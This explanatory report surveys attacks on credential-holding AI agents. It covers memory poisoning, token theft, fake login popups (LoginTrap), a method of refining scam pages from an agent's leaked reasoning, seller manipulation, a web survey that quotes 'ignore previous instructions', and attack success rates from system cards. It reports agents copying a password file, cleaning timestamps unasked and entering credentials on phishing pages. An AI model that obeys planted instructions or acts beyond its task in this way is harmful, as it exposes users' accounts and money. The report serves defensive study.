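Check Point Research (2026) documented the mechanism in a real intrusion, though the agent belonged to the attacker. To get Claude Code, a coding agent, to help break into computers, the attacker pasted a long hacking guide into CLAUDE.md, a file the agent loads at the start of every session. Later sessions therefore started with the rules and techniques in the file, and the attacker didn't have to persuade the model again. After gaining full control of a civil registry's server, the agent copied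 a password file and cleaned up timestamps without being asked.

To stop this, the provider would have had to screen the file each time the agent loaded it, as it might screen a new request. An attacker who wants to poison somebody else's agent must also get the text into its memory, through injection, a malicious skill or malware. Providers can make that harder by asking the user before the agent saves anything from a web page or a stranger's message. If the agent also records where each note came from, the user may be able to find the bad one afterwards.

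### Theft of stored tokens

Infostealers are programs that copy passwords, cookies and other secrets from an infected computer and send them to criminals. They are much older than consumer agents and often arrive with pirated games or unofficial downloads.

In the infection that Hudson Rock found in February, malware took the victim's OpenClaw folder, including the gateway token, the device's private key and the agent's memory files. The malware collected files by type and folder name and had no feature specific to OpenClaw, but Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon build such features. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that by October, Symantec had found new versions of the Aoki infostealer that look for session files and keys from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and several coding assistants. Earlier versions had ignored AI tools. The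 same month, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point had identified an infostealer named Aokigahara with similar targets.

In August, Anthropic signed some Claude users out and removed their saved payment cards because criminals were using their stolen sessions. In a notice quoted in *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic blamed general-purpose malware with no connection to Claude. On a small number of Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, the same family that VirusTotal found behind the "Yahoo Finance" skill.

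Malwarebytes thinks the thieves probably wanted free use of paid Claude accounts, and says the accounts and any exposed data could also be useful for fraud. So the August thefts are good evidence that criminals want AI sessions, but they don't show criminals using a victim's assistant to get into email or shopping accounts.

Okta, which sells login security, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines that criminals gave away on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It found 561 Anthropic session tokens from 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. It also found 9,213 unexpired Google tokens, but Google uses the same login for all its services, so many of those people may never have used its AI. An unexpired token may not work, because the service may have cancelled the session. Okta also found 24 valid API keys, which let software use an AI service at the owner's expense.

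Device-bound session credentials would have made many of these tokens useless to thieves, because they tie a login to one computer and a copied token fails anywhere else. Chrome 145 for Windows supports them, but each website has to support them too, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage. They also don't remove the malware, which may still be able to misuse a session on the victim's own computer. Users of ordinary sessions have to remove the malware before they log in again, or it can copy the new session too.

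### Why an agent's files are worth more than a password

In Hudson Rock's case, the thief got the victim's gateway token, a private key and the agent's memory files. That is more than a thief gets from a stolen password, which usually opens one account and may not work without a second login factor. The key could let the thief sign messages as the victim's device and potentially pass checks meant to keep unknown devices out. The memory files probably held private messages, daily activities and upcoming appointments. A thief who knows about these appointments could wait until the victim is on a long flight before redirecting a refund.

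A thief who can also give the agent orders doesn't need to steal the login for each shop or mailbox, because the agent already has access. Recovery is also harder, because the user has to replace the gateway token and the device key, sign out of each session and withdraw each connected app's permission. The user can't replace the private history in the memory files.

### What antivirus tools can see

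Antivirus tools mainly look for malicious programs, so they do best against attacks that install one.

| Attack | What antivirus may catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill | Malware downloaded during setup | A skill file that contains only instructions |
| Exposed agent | Malware that an intruder installs afterwards | The open port and a stranger's commands |
| Forged click | An extension already known to be malicious | The click itself, which happens inside the browser |
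| Changed tool description | Very little | New text from a server the user has approved |
| Poisoned memory | Malware that edits the memory file | A false note that the agent saved itself |
| Stolen tokens | Known infostealers | Use of the token on the thief's computer |

Even accurate detection can come too late to prevent theft. The 16 engines that recognised the Mac malware behind "Yahoo Finance" were examining a file that VirusTotal had already tracked down, so the result doesn't show how many would have stopped the malware on a user's computer before it copied the passwords.

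## How can an agent be cheated while still doing its task?

If a seller gets an agent to buy the wrong watch, the agent has still done its task of buying a watch. There may be no malicious program, open port or similar sign of an attack for a defender to find.

### Two attacker goals

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two attacker goals. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent leave its task. For example, a shopping agent might sign in to the user's bank and wire money to the attacker. In outcome manipulation, the agent stays on its task but the attacker steers the result. For example, the user might want a watch from a well-known brand, but text planted by a seller gets the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable brand.

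An action monitor, which examines what an agent is about to do, has a fair chance of stopping the bank transfer, because buying a watch doesn't require wiring money to a stranger. The copied watch is much harder to catch, because the user asked for a purchase, the shop is genuine and the price is plausible. The monitor would have to work out which watch the user would have chosen, which means doing the shopping again, probably from the same listings. Asking the user to confirm has a similar weakness, since the user sees the watch in the basket but not the ones the agent passed over. Even an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance can pick the wrong product.

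### A login step that fits any task

Some attacks add a step to the task instead of changing its result. MUZZLE did this with a fake "verification step" in an attack tailored to a known task. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need to know the task.

The attacker copies a real web page and adds a popup with a login button, a close button and a message of a sentence or two saying why the visitor should log in first. The login button leads to the attacker's own login form. GPT-4o writes the message from the content of the page. Two stand-in models, one of which is reminded to avoid suspicious instructions, then predict what an agent would do. If both predict that the agent would try to log in, the attacker uses the message. Otherwise the attacker's program rewrites it and tests it again. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's agent.

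Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 80 copied pages with 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as searching for information or comparing content. They ran the BrowserUse agent with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked the false login in 93% of tasks and entered private information in 86%. With each model, every page led to at least one theft within nine attempts. The researchers also ran GPT-4o in three agents with different designs, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. They suspect that agents that are good at completing workflows are also likely to complete the false login.

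These rates apply only once an agent has reached a phishing page, and don't measure how often that happens. The researchers also put the invented personal details in the agent's background information, where the model could read them. A product that keeps passwords away from its model should leak less, although the model may still have the user's name and address. Unlike the copied watch, a false login can be checked by its web address. A password manager that fills in a password only on the site where the user saved it would leave the attacker's form empty. Guo and colleagues report that adding defences to the agent's instructions and supervising its actions reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them.

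### Scam shops and talkative agents

Ordinary scams can work on agents without any injected instructions. In August 2025, Guardio, a security company that sells scam protection to consumers, published tests of Perplexity's Comet browser in *Scamlexity*. Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and asked for an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet put the watch in the basket and filled in the user's saved address and card details without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't say how often the scam worked.

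Guardio also posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager and sent an email from a new ProtonMail address with a link to a real phishing page. Comet treated the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and helped the user fill in the login form. The user never saw the odd sender address, which is the clue most people would have had.

In March 2026, Guardio showed how a scammer could improve such a page. The researchers recorded the traffic between their own copy of Comet and Perplexity's servers. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* reports that this traffic contained a running account of what the agent saw, planned and flagged as suspicious, in far more detail than the chat panel showed. The researchers gave this account to a second AI, which rewrote the scam page to remove whatever Comet had flagged.

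The test page was for a pet shop where the user had supposedly registered by accident, and the user asked Comet to log in and submit a refund form. Comet rejected the crude first version with a strong phishing warning. The second version looked more professional and drew a milder warning that its details were generic. By the third, Comet was also reading the page's structure, and it objected to a notice about a login from a new device, a scare tactic that works well on people but here counted against the page. On the fourth version, Comet entered the user's login details and reported that it had submitted the refund form, which didn't exist. The whole process took under four minutes.

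This was one run against one browser, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably. The victim's agent would see only the finished page, because the scammer can do all the testing on a copy of the product. Guardio recommends that agents stop without explaining exactly why. That would probably slow a scammer down, but LoginTrap refined its messages without seeing the target agent's reasoning. Another drawback is that honest users may think the agent has simply failed and log in by hand.

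### Who pays for an attack?

In a genuine shop, an attacker may control only a listing or a review. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built a benchmark called StakeBench to test what can be done with that much access. They classify attacks by who bears the harm:

- Users can suffer unwanted purchases, tampered orders and leaked personal or payment details.
- Sellers can suffer slanted reviews, false ratings, and cancelled or inflated orders.
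- The platform suffers when planted text imitates its official notices, gets the agent to skip required steps or traps it in a loop.

The benchmark has 264 cases in an imitation shop, and 156 of them use indirect injection. In the other 108, the attacker changes the user's own request, which requires much more access. Wang and colleagues ran each case three times on two agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On NanoBrowser, the indirect attacks succeeded in 41.7% of runs with GPT-5 and 68.6% with Gemini. On BrowserUse, they succeeded in about 53% with either model. A model's resistance to these attacks in one agent is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in another.

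In each run, the researchers recorded separately whether the attack succeeded and whether it seriously disrupted the user's task. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time but disrupted the task in fewer than 19% of runs, so in at least 31% of runs the attacker succeeded while the user's task went ahead more or less normally. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism". Attacks on sellers succeeded more often, in 57% to 60% of runs, and were more disruptive. Nearly all the attacks were also counted as harming the platform, partly because the researchers had assigned a platform harm in advance to every indirect attack on a user or seller.

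In another test relevant to the copied watch, the researchers planted text that promoted a product in the category the user wanted, a product from another category, or a goal other than a purchase.

| What the planted text promoted | Success on BrowserUse | Success on NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A product in the category the user wanted | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| A product from another category | 30.6% | 27.8% |
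| A goal other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% |

The attack that a monitor or user would find hardest to notice was therefore also the most likely to work.

Many of the attacks failed because the agent went wrong before it reached the planted text, rather than because it resisted. The purchase attack on BrowserUse succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started at the shop's homepage and in 97.2% when it started at the planted text. Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack success rates are a lower bound for more capable agents. That holds only if newer models are no better at ignoring planted text, which StakeBench didn't test.

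False claims in a product photo can also manipulate an agent. In a small experiment with three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the photo of the least popular pack. The agent then chose that pack 76.7% of the time, up from 10%. When the page also showed a low rating for the pack, the agent chose it 23.3% of the time.

### What sways a shopping agent

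A seller can influence an agent without giving it any instructions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products' positions, randomly changed their labels, prices, ratings and review counts, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one for a typical person.

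A standard model of choice separates the effects by giving each feature a weight. A product's score *U* is the sum of its features' weights, and the chance that the agent picks it is exp(*U*) divided by the total of exp(*U*) over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies a product's odds of being picked by about 2.9. The effects on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time were as follows:

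| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Fake reviews that raised this product's average rating by a tenth of a star would double its sales to agents running on GPT-4.1. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it, and telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Sellers who pay for a top spot may therefore gain far more from the placement than they lose from the "Sponsored" label.

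Sellers can also use AI to adapt their listings to these preferences. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing any features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the rest raised the product's market share by 9 to 24 percentage points. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit published in October, measures the influence of a seller's cue in money, by varying the price until it offsets the cue.

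Outright lies had mixed results in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of a simulated market. Customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for the offer they preferred. Some businesses' descriptions included fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors, while other businesses injected instructions.

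Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, although an injection disguised as an emergency notice had some success with Gemini. Injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business when the agent used GPT-4o or either of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models. Better models thus seem more resistant to crude manipulation.

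They didn't help against a simpler bias towards the first offer a model received. Every model accepted that offer 60% to 100% of the time, and in some conditions Sonnet 4.5 never chose a later one. A business could exploit this without lying, by answering faster than its competitors. Bansal and colleagues warn that such agents would reward speed over price and quality.

### Sellers who put the agent to work

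Some assistants make suggestions without being asked, based on what they know about the user. An agent that sees a trip in the calendar might recommend luggage. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether a company could get such an agent to promote its product by planting instructions in the product's information.

The company knows nothing about the user and gains no access to their data. Its text gives the agent general instructions to keep the company's product at the centre of the comparison, connect it to what the agent knows about the user, and offer to help with the next steps. The agent fills in the personal details itself and makes a suggestion, and the user decides.

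The researchers tested proactive agents in three environments, with 144 decisions per condition and three candidate products per decision. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models played the user. In one environment, PARE, the planted directions raised the share of simulated users who approved the company's product from 9.5% to 86.9%. The share rose by 47.0 percentage points in TGL and 33.7 in ProPerSim.

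The personal connection raised approval the most. When GPT-5 played both roles in PARE, keeping the product in focus alone raised approval from 11.8% to 43.8%, and adding the personal connection brought it to 79.9%. Adding offers of help instead didn't raise approval above 43.8%, but all three directions together reached 88.2%. The researchers also replayed some suggestions in different versions. Making an impersonal pitch about twice as long barely helped, and the simulated users rejected every pitch that described a configuration that didn't match their needs, so the attack works best when what the agent tells the user is true.

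It also continued through longer conversations. In 25 tasks where the user could object or hesitate, such as taking on an unpaid responsibility, full approval rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%).

Real people may be harder or easier to persuade than models playing them. The promoted product also always met the user's basic requirements, and the attack worked less well when the product was worse than the alternatives. Even so, the experiment shows a problem with relying on the user's approval. The user reads an accurate, personal recommendation and can't tell that the seller chose the product first and the agent found the reasons afterwards. A check for leaks would also find nothing, because no private data leaves the agent.

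### Where persuasion ends and attack begins

Most attempts by shops to influence buyers aren't attacks. Piet and colleagues count content as an attack on the agent only if it wouldn't also mislead a person. Suppose a user wants the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200. An instruction in a review to ignore the budget and buy a $2,000 pair is an attack. False praise for the second-best pair under $200 falls outside their definition, because a person could believe it too.

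The distinction is useful because the various tricks deceive different parties, and different companies are in a position to stop them.

| Influence | Whom it deceives | About what | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid ranking with a label | Nobody, though the agent may still favour the position | Nothing | No deception to catch |
| Paid ranking without a label | User and agent | Why the product is at the top | The platform, if it isn't the one selling the spot |
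| Misleading review | User and agent | The product | The platform, for example by checking who bought it |
| Hidden instruction | The agent | Who is giving the orders | The agent provider or the platform |
| Fake shop | User and agent | Who is selling | The browser or a security vendor |

Piet and colleagues assume that website owners are trustworthy, so their analysis doesn't cover a shop that secretly sells its rankings. Their test is also less clear when agents and people respond differently. For example, a truthful description tuned to an agent's preferences might not persuade a human shopper. Calling that description an attack seems odd, but the user may still end up with a worse product.

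Another way to draw the line is by what the text's writer has the authority to do. Wang and colleagues argue in the study of proactive agents that permission to publish information about a product doesn't include authority to direct the user's agent. By that standard, the company's planted directions are an attack even though the facts around them are true, while the tuned description is only marketing. This standard is also easier to enforce, because a detector can look for orders addressed to an agent but can't tell from a glowing review whether the reviewer owned the headphones.

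Neither test covers an agent provider that itself takes money from sellers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that disclosure norms for advertising inside conversational agents are still emerging. If a provider tells its agent to favour an advertiser, nobody has injected anything and the agent is following legitimate instructions. Only the user is deceived, and whether the provider has broken a duty of loyalty is a legal question.

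## How often do attacks occur, and how often do they succeed?

Researchers staged most of the known hijackings of agents that hold a user's credentials, using test accounts. Finding out how often other people attempt such attacks requires searching ordinary web pages for planted instructions.

### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers and published attacks, added variants with synonyms, and found 27,860 matches for the resulting 3,963 phrases. Many matches were tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted them, partly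 in groups and partly one by one, and confirmed 12,075 as instructions meant for a machine.

These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened a hundred random pages a day would take more than three years, on average, to find one. But agents don't browse at random, and the rate varied by type of site. The most popular sites generally had lower rates, though shopping and job-listing sites had elevated rates even among popular sites. Banking sites had comparatively low rates.

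Many of the instructions would never reach a custodial agent. At least 5,408 were in HTTP headers, the technical details a server sends ahead of the page. An agent that works from a screenshot or the page's text doesn't receive these headers.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the 12,075 instructions themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that outsiders supply and the site hosts, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user posts. Attackers have so far made little visible use of comments and replies, where planted text worked best in MUZZLE's tests.

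To study the instructions' purposes, Khodayari and colleagues added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387. An instruction could have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions found | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal information | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
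| Expose bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Extract data | 13 | Reveal your standing instructions |

Most of these instructions aren't attempts at theft. A site owner who tells visiting software to return random numbers probably wants to spoil an unauthorised copy of the site, and gains no access to anyone's account. An agent holding a user's credentials might fail at its task if it obeyed, but that wouldn't empty the user's bank account. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were for the system prompt and only four were for other secrets. The promotional text, which included 1,040 instructions to promote a product or other content, is more relevant to shoppers because it is the outcome manipulation that Piet and colleagues describe.

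Much of the injected text is also old. Of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection, so those injections can't have been written with the agents of late 2026 in mind.

The researchers then tested whether the instructions worked. They picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, supplying each page in four formats. They ran each combination once, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Closed-source models such as GPT followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials.

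Plain text helped the attacker because removing a page's formatting also removes the signs that some of its text was hidden. Some of the apparent resistance in other formats was due to errors. About a quarter of the trials that used the server's raw response ended in an error because long pages exceeded some models' input limits. In six trials, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway.

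The trials measured whether a summary changed. The models had no accounts or payment cards to misuse, so the 1.6% isn't an estimate of how often an agent that holds a user's credentials would hand them over or misuse them.

### What a keyword search misses

The count of one page in 124,000 is a lower bound, possibly far below the true figure. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the instructions they found tell the model to abandon its current task, but this is partly because many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions". The false login messages in LoginTrap contain no such phrase, and a fake "verification step" doesn't need one, so a search like this could miss both. These were the attacks that got agents to reveal passwords in the laboratory.

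The search could also miss instructions that are written in other languages, spelled in disguised ways or placed inside images. A dishonest site can recognise AI agents and show the instructions only to them, so the archive's crawler receives a harmless page.

For agents that hold a user's credentials, the largest gap in the data is content behind a login. Common Crawl collects public pages, so it contains no mailboxes or private messages and underrepresents social media feeds. Many of the successful demonstration attacks on consumer products began with an email or calendar invitation. Only the companies that run the mailboxes can count the malicious instructions that arrive in them.

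### Criminal use and consumer losses

Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis of Common Crawl that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They also cite Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, which found disguised and changing injections in its own internet data. Neither report estimates what share of the web is affected, so the 32% rise could be from a very small number.

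There is better evidence of crimes that did not require tricking a consumer's agent with planted text. Criminals published malicious OpenClaw skills that installed password stealers, and they used stolen Claude sessions. In the intrusion that Check Point documented, the attacker used their own agent to break into servers.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a consumer who lost money because an indirect prompt injection took over their agent.

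The lack of reported thefts is only somewhat reassuring, because victims may not recognize an attack. If an attacker gets an agent to buy a gift card from a logged-in session, the shop records an ordinary purchase. The user may blame a leaked password or a clumsy agent, and a user who receives a counterfeit watch may never suspect anything. It is also possible that criminals have made few attempts so far, since they already know how to make money from infostealers, which work even on people who have no agent. Large-scale thefts would probably have surfaced through disputed card payments, so losses have most likely been small, though nobody has the data to say how small.

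### What the developers publish

Developers publish their own measurements in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. To interpret them, readers need to know how many tries the attacker had and whether the percentage is of tries or of targets.

Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often attacks succeeded in tests of browser use. The company prepared 110 web environments that the model had never seen in training. It then replayed attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, with 10 tries in each environment. Without extra safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 tries (2.64%) succeeded, in 10 of the 110 environments. With Anthropic's strongest detectors switched on, none succeeded.

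Anthropic tested computer use, where the agent operates a desktop through its screen, with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade adapts its attacks and made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, with or without the detector.

OpenAI published figures for GPT-5.6 in a system card update on 3 August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on the Sol version, in which the user tries to override the rules. In the indirect tests, where attacks are hidden in material like emails and web pages, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol's indirect rate was about 75 times its direct rate, so the direct rate alone would give the owner of a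 custodial agent the wrong impression.

These numbers come from different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the two companies. A shared test allows a closer comparison, and Gray Swan built one from its public competitions, working with developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. In one three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made more than 240,000 attempts. More than 8,000 succeeded, or about one in thirty. To succeed, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and give a final reply that met certain conditions, such as not revealing the attack to the user.

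The version of the test in Anthropic's card has 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. It provides the best available comparison with Google's models.

| Model | Success within 1 try | Within 10 tries | Within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |

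Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, and attacks on most of the others succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time within 15 tries. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic, whose models did best, chose to publish them. The results may also understate Claude's advantage, because Gray Swan tested it without its special protections against injection, while rivals' public services may have had theirs running. Fable 5.1 did worse than its average in computer use, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 tries, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in tool use.

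Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own user less often than the other models in the comparison. This weakness is separate from injection, but it could matter if a thief has the token that lets them give the agent orders.

A newer or more capable model isn't always harder to hijack. In the browser test without safeguards, 0.28% of attack attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, about a tenth of the rate for Fable 5.1. In computer use, Sonnet 5 had the higher rate, at 2.25% compared with 0.07% for Fable 5.1.

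Anthropic's products pass some requests to an older model when a filter flags possible hacking or dangerous biology, so the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. In the browser test, the session switched to Claude Opus 4.8 in 11% of tries, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against that model. The attacker succeeded in roughly one in six tries that reached Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in a hundred that Fable 5.1 handled alone. An attacker might be able to cause the switch by including text that looks like hacking.

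### How small rates add up

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*. It then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

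| Success per try | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries | Within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Repeated tries are rarely independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan results for a model from late 2025. A single try at a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. If the tries were independent, the rates would be about 38% and 99%, which is close to the result for ten tries but much too high for a hundred.

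The usual reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. If one agent in ten gives way in 10% of tries and the other nine never do, the average is 1% per try. After 100 tries on each agent, the attacker has beaten almost all of the weak ones, or about 10% of the total, rather than the 63% expected if every agent gave way 1% of the time. Anthropic's browser results have this pattern. If the 2.64% rate had applied equally everywhere, ten tries at each of the 110 environments should have broken into about 26 of them, but the attacks broke into 10.

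Attempts are also not always independent, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. Guardio's scam page, for example, succeeded on its fourth version. In a test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models, the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% once the attacker could spread the attempt over several turns, according to VentureBeat. Those were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Someone who plants text on a page gets less feedback, but can often buy the same product and practise on it. However, repeated failures against a real user give the provider more chances to notice the attack, as Anthropic points out.

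The calculation is easier for an attacker who doesn't care which user gets robbed. Anthropic notes that one email can go to a thousand inboxes. If *N* agents read it and each follows its instructions with probability *p*, the expected number of hijacked agents is *N* × *p*, whether or not the outcomes are independent. At 0.1%, a million readings would produce a thousand hijackings on average. The average could mislead here too, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same text, so one email might hijack no agents and the next a great many.

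### The same model against a better attacker

A published rate describes the attacker as much as the model. The clearest evidence comes from coding agents, where Anthropic tested the same models on the same 40 scenarios with two versions of Shade. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both had 200 tries per scenario, and these are the rates per try with the models' extended reasoning on and the injection detector off:

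| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 looked considerably safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less safe against the stronger one. All of Fable 5.1's failures against the stronger attacker came from the older model that stood in for it. Anthropic considers the test much harsher than real life because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test's own scenarios. Criminals usually can't practice on a particular person's accounts, but they can practice on a popular shop and on the standard settings of a popular agent.

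Ordinary updates to a test have a similar but smaller effect. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 tries on Gray Swan's test. The figure for Opus 5 in the later Fable 5.1 card is 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also started running the test with the switch to older models in place, but it found that the switch did not make the model weaker on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the more likely explanation.

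This makes it hard to measure progress from one year to the next. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a browser test in which an adaptive attacker had 100 tries per environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The 2.64% for Fable 5.1 is lower than 8.0%, but it comes from replayed attacks with 10 tries, so the difference can't all be credited to the model. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the current browser test, the rate fell from 6.04% for Fable 5 to 2.64% for Fable 5.1.

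### Zero in the test, hijacked on stage

The Decoder also reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers, but at about the same time, researchers at Black Hat were showing how to hijack AI browsers.

Artem Chaikin, whose work for Brave had uncovered a flaw in Comet a year earlier, gave a talk on AI browsers in August 2026. According to Aviatrix, a security vendor, the talk showed that hidden instructions in web content could lead to stolen data and account takeovers in Opera's AI browser, Comet and ChatGPT Atlas. The attacks worked even though the browsers by then gave the model standing instructions about untrusted text, tagged web content to distinguish it from the user's request, and asked the user to approve some actions.

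Aviatrix doesn't say how many attempts were made, so the findings show that the attacks were possible but not how often they would work. The same applies to Zenity's conference demonstrations, which Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* summarizes as five AI browsers hijacked by a single email. The researchers could write as many drafts of that email as they needed, even if the victim receives only one.

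This partly explains how Zenity could successfully attack Claude in Chrome around the same time that Anthropic was measuring a success rate of zero. Anthropic tested a fixed set of attacks, while Zenity could keep looking for new ones. The settings may also have differed, since Anthropic got its results with safeguards on.

The true success rate of attacks can be above zero even if none succeed in a test. When *n* independent trials produce no successes, the upper limit for the true rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For the 110 environments in the Fable 5.1 test, that is 2.7% of environments. The limit also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, and a competent attacker would choose different ones.

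In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. It also described an automated attacker that it had trained to find injections that worked on Atlas, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. In one of these injections, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email got it to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI updated Atlas by training it to resist such attacks. GPT-Red, the attacker in the GPT-5.6 tests, was also trained by reinforcement learning. Eight months after the Atlas update, Chaikin and Zenity each found attacks that still worked on it.

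## Can a separate detector stop an attack?

If a model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's, a second program can check the model's inputs and outputs. This detector may be another language model, a small classifier or a list of rules. It only has to judge whether something is malicious, not book or buy anything.

Giving a model only the job of detecting attacks does seem to help. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models carry out tasks on pages with planted instructions, and separately asked the same models whether the pages contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instructions, it had also flagged them in the other test. So a model can follow planted instructions during a task even though it would recognize them if asked to look for an attack.

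### Four places to put a detector

In the shoe return, a detector could examine the fake return email before the agent reads it, examine the agent's attempt to change the refund, or follow the whole session from the email to the theft of the gift card code. It could instead watch the device's network traffic, where only the connection to the attacker's address would look odd.

| Position | What it sees | What it tends to miss | Delay | Privacy cost |
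|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | Pages, emails and files before the model reads them | Requests that read like ordinary business, and forged clicks | A check on every page | It reads all the mail the agent reads |
| Proposed action | A command, web address or form entry before it takes effect | A bad choice that fits the task, such as the copied watch | A check on every action | Low if the check runs on the device |
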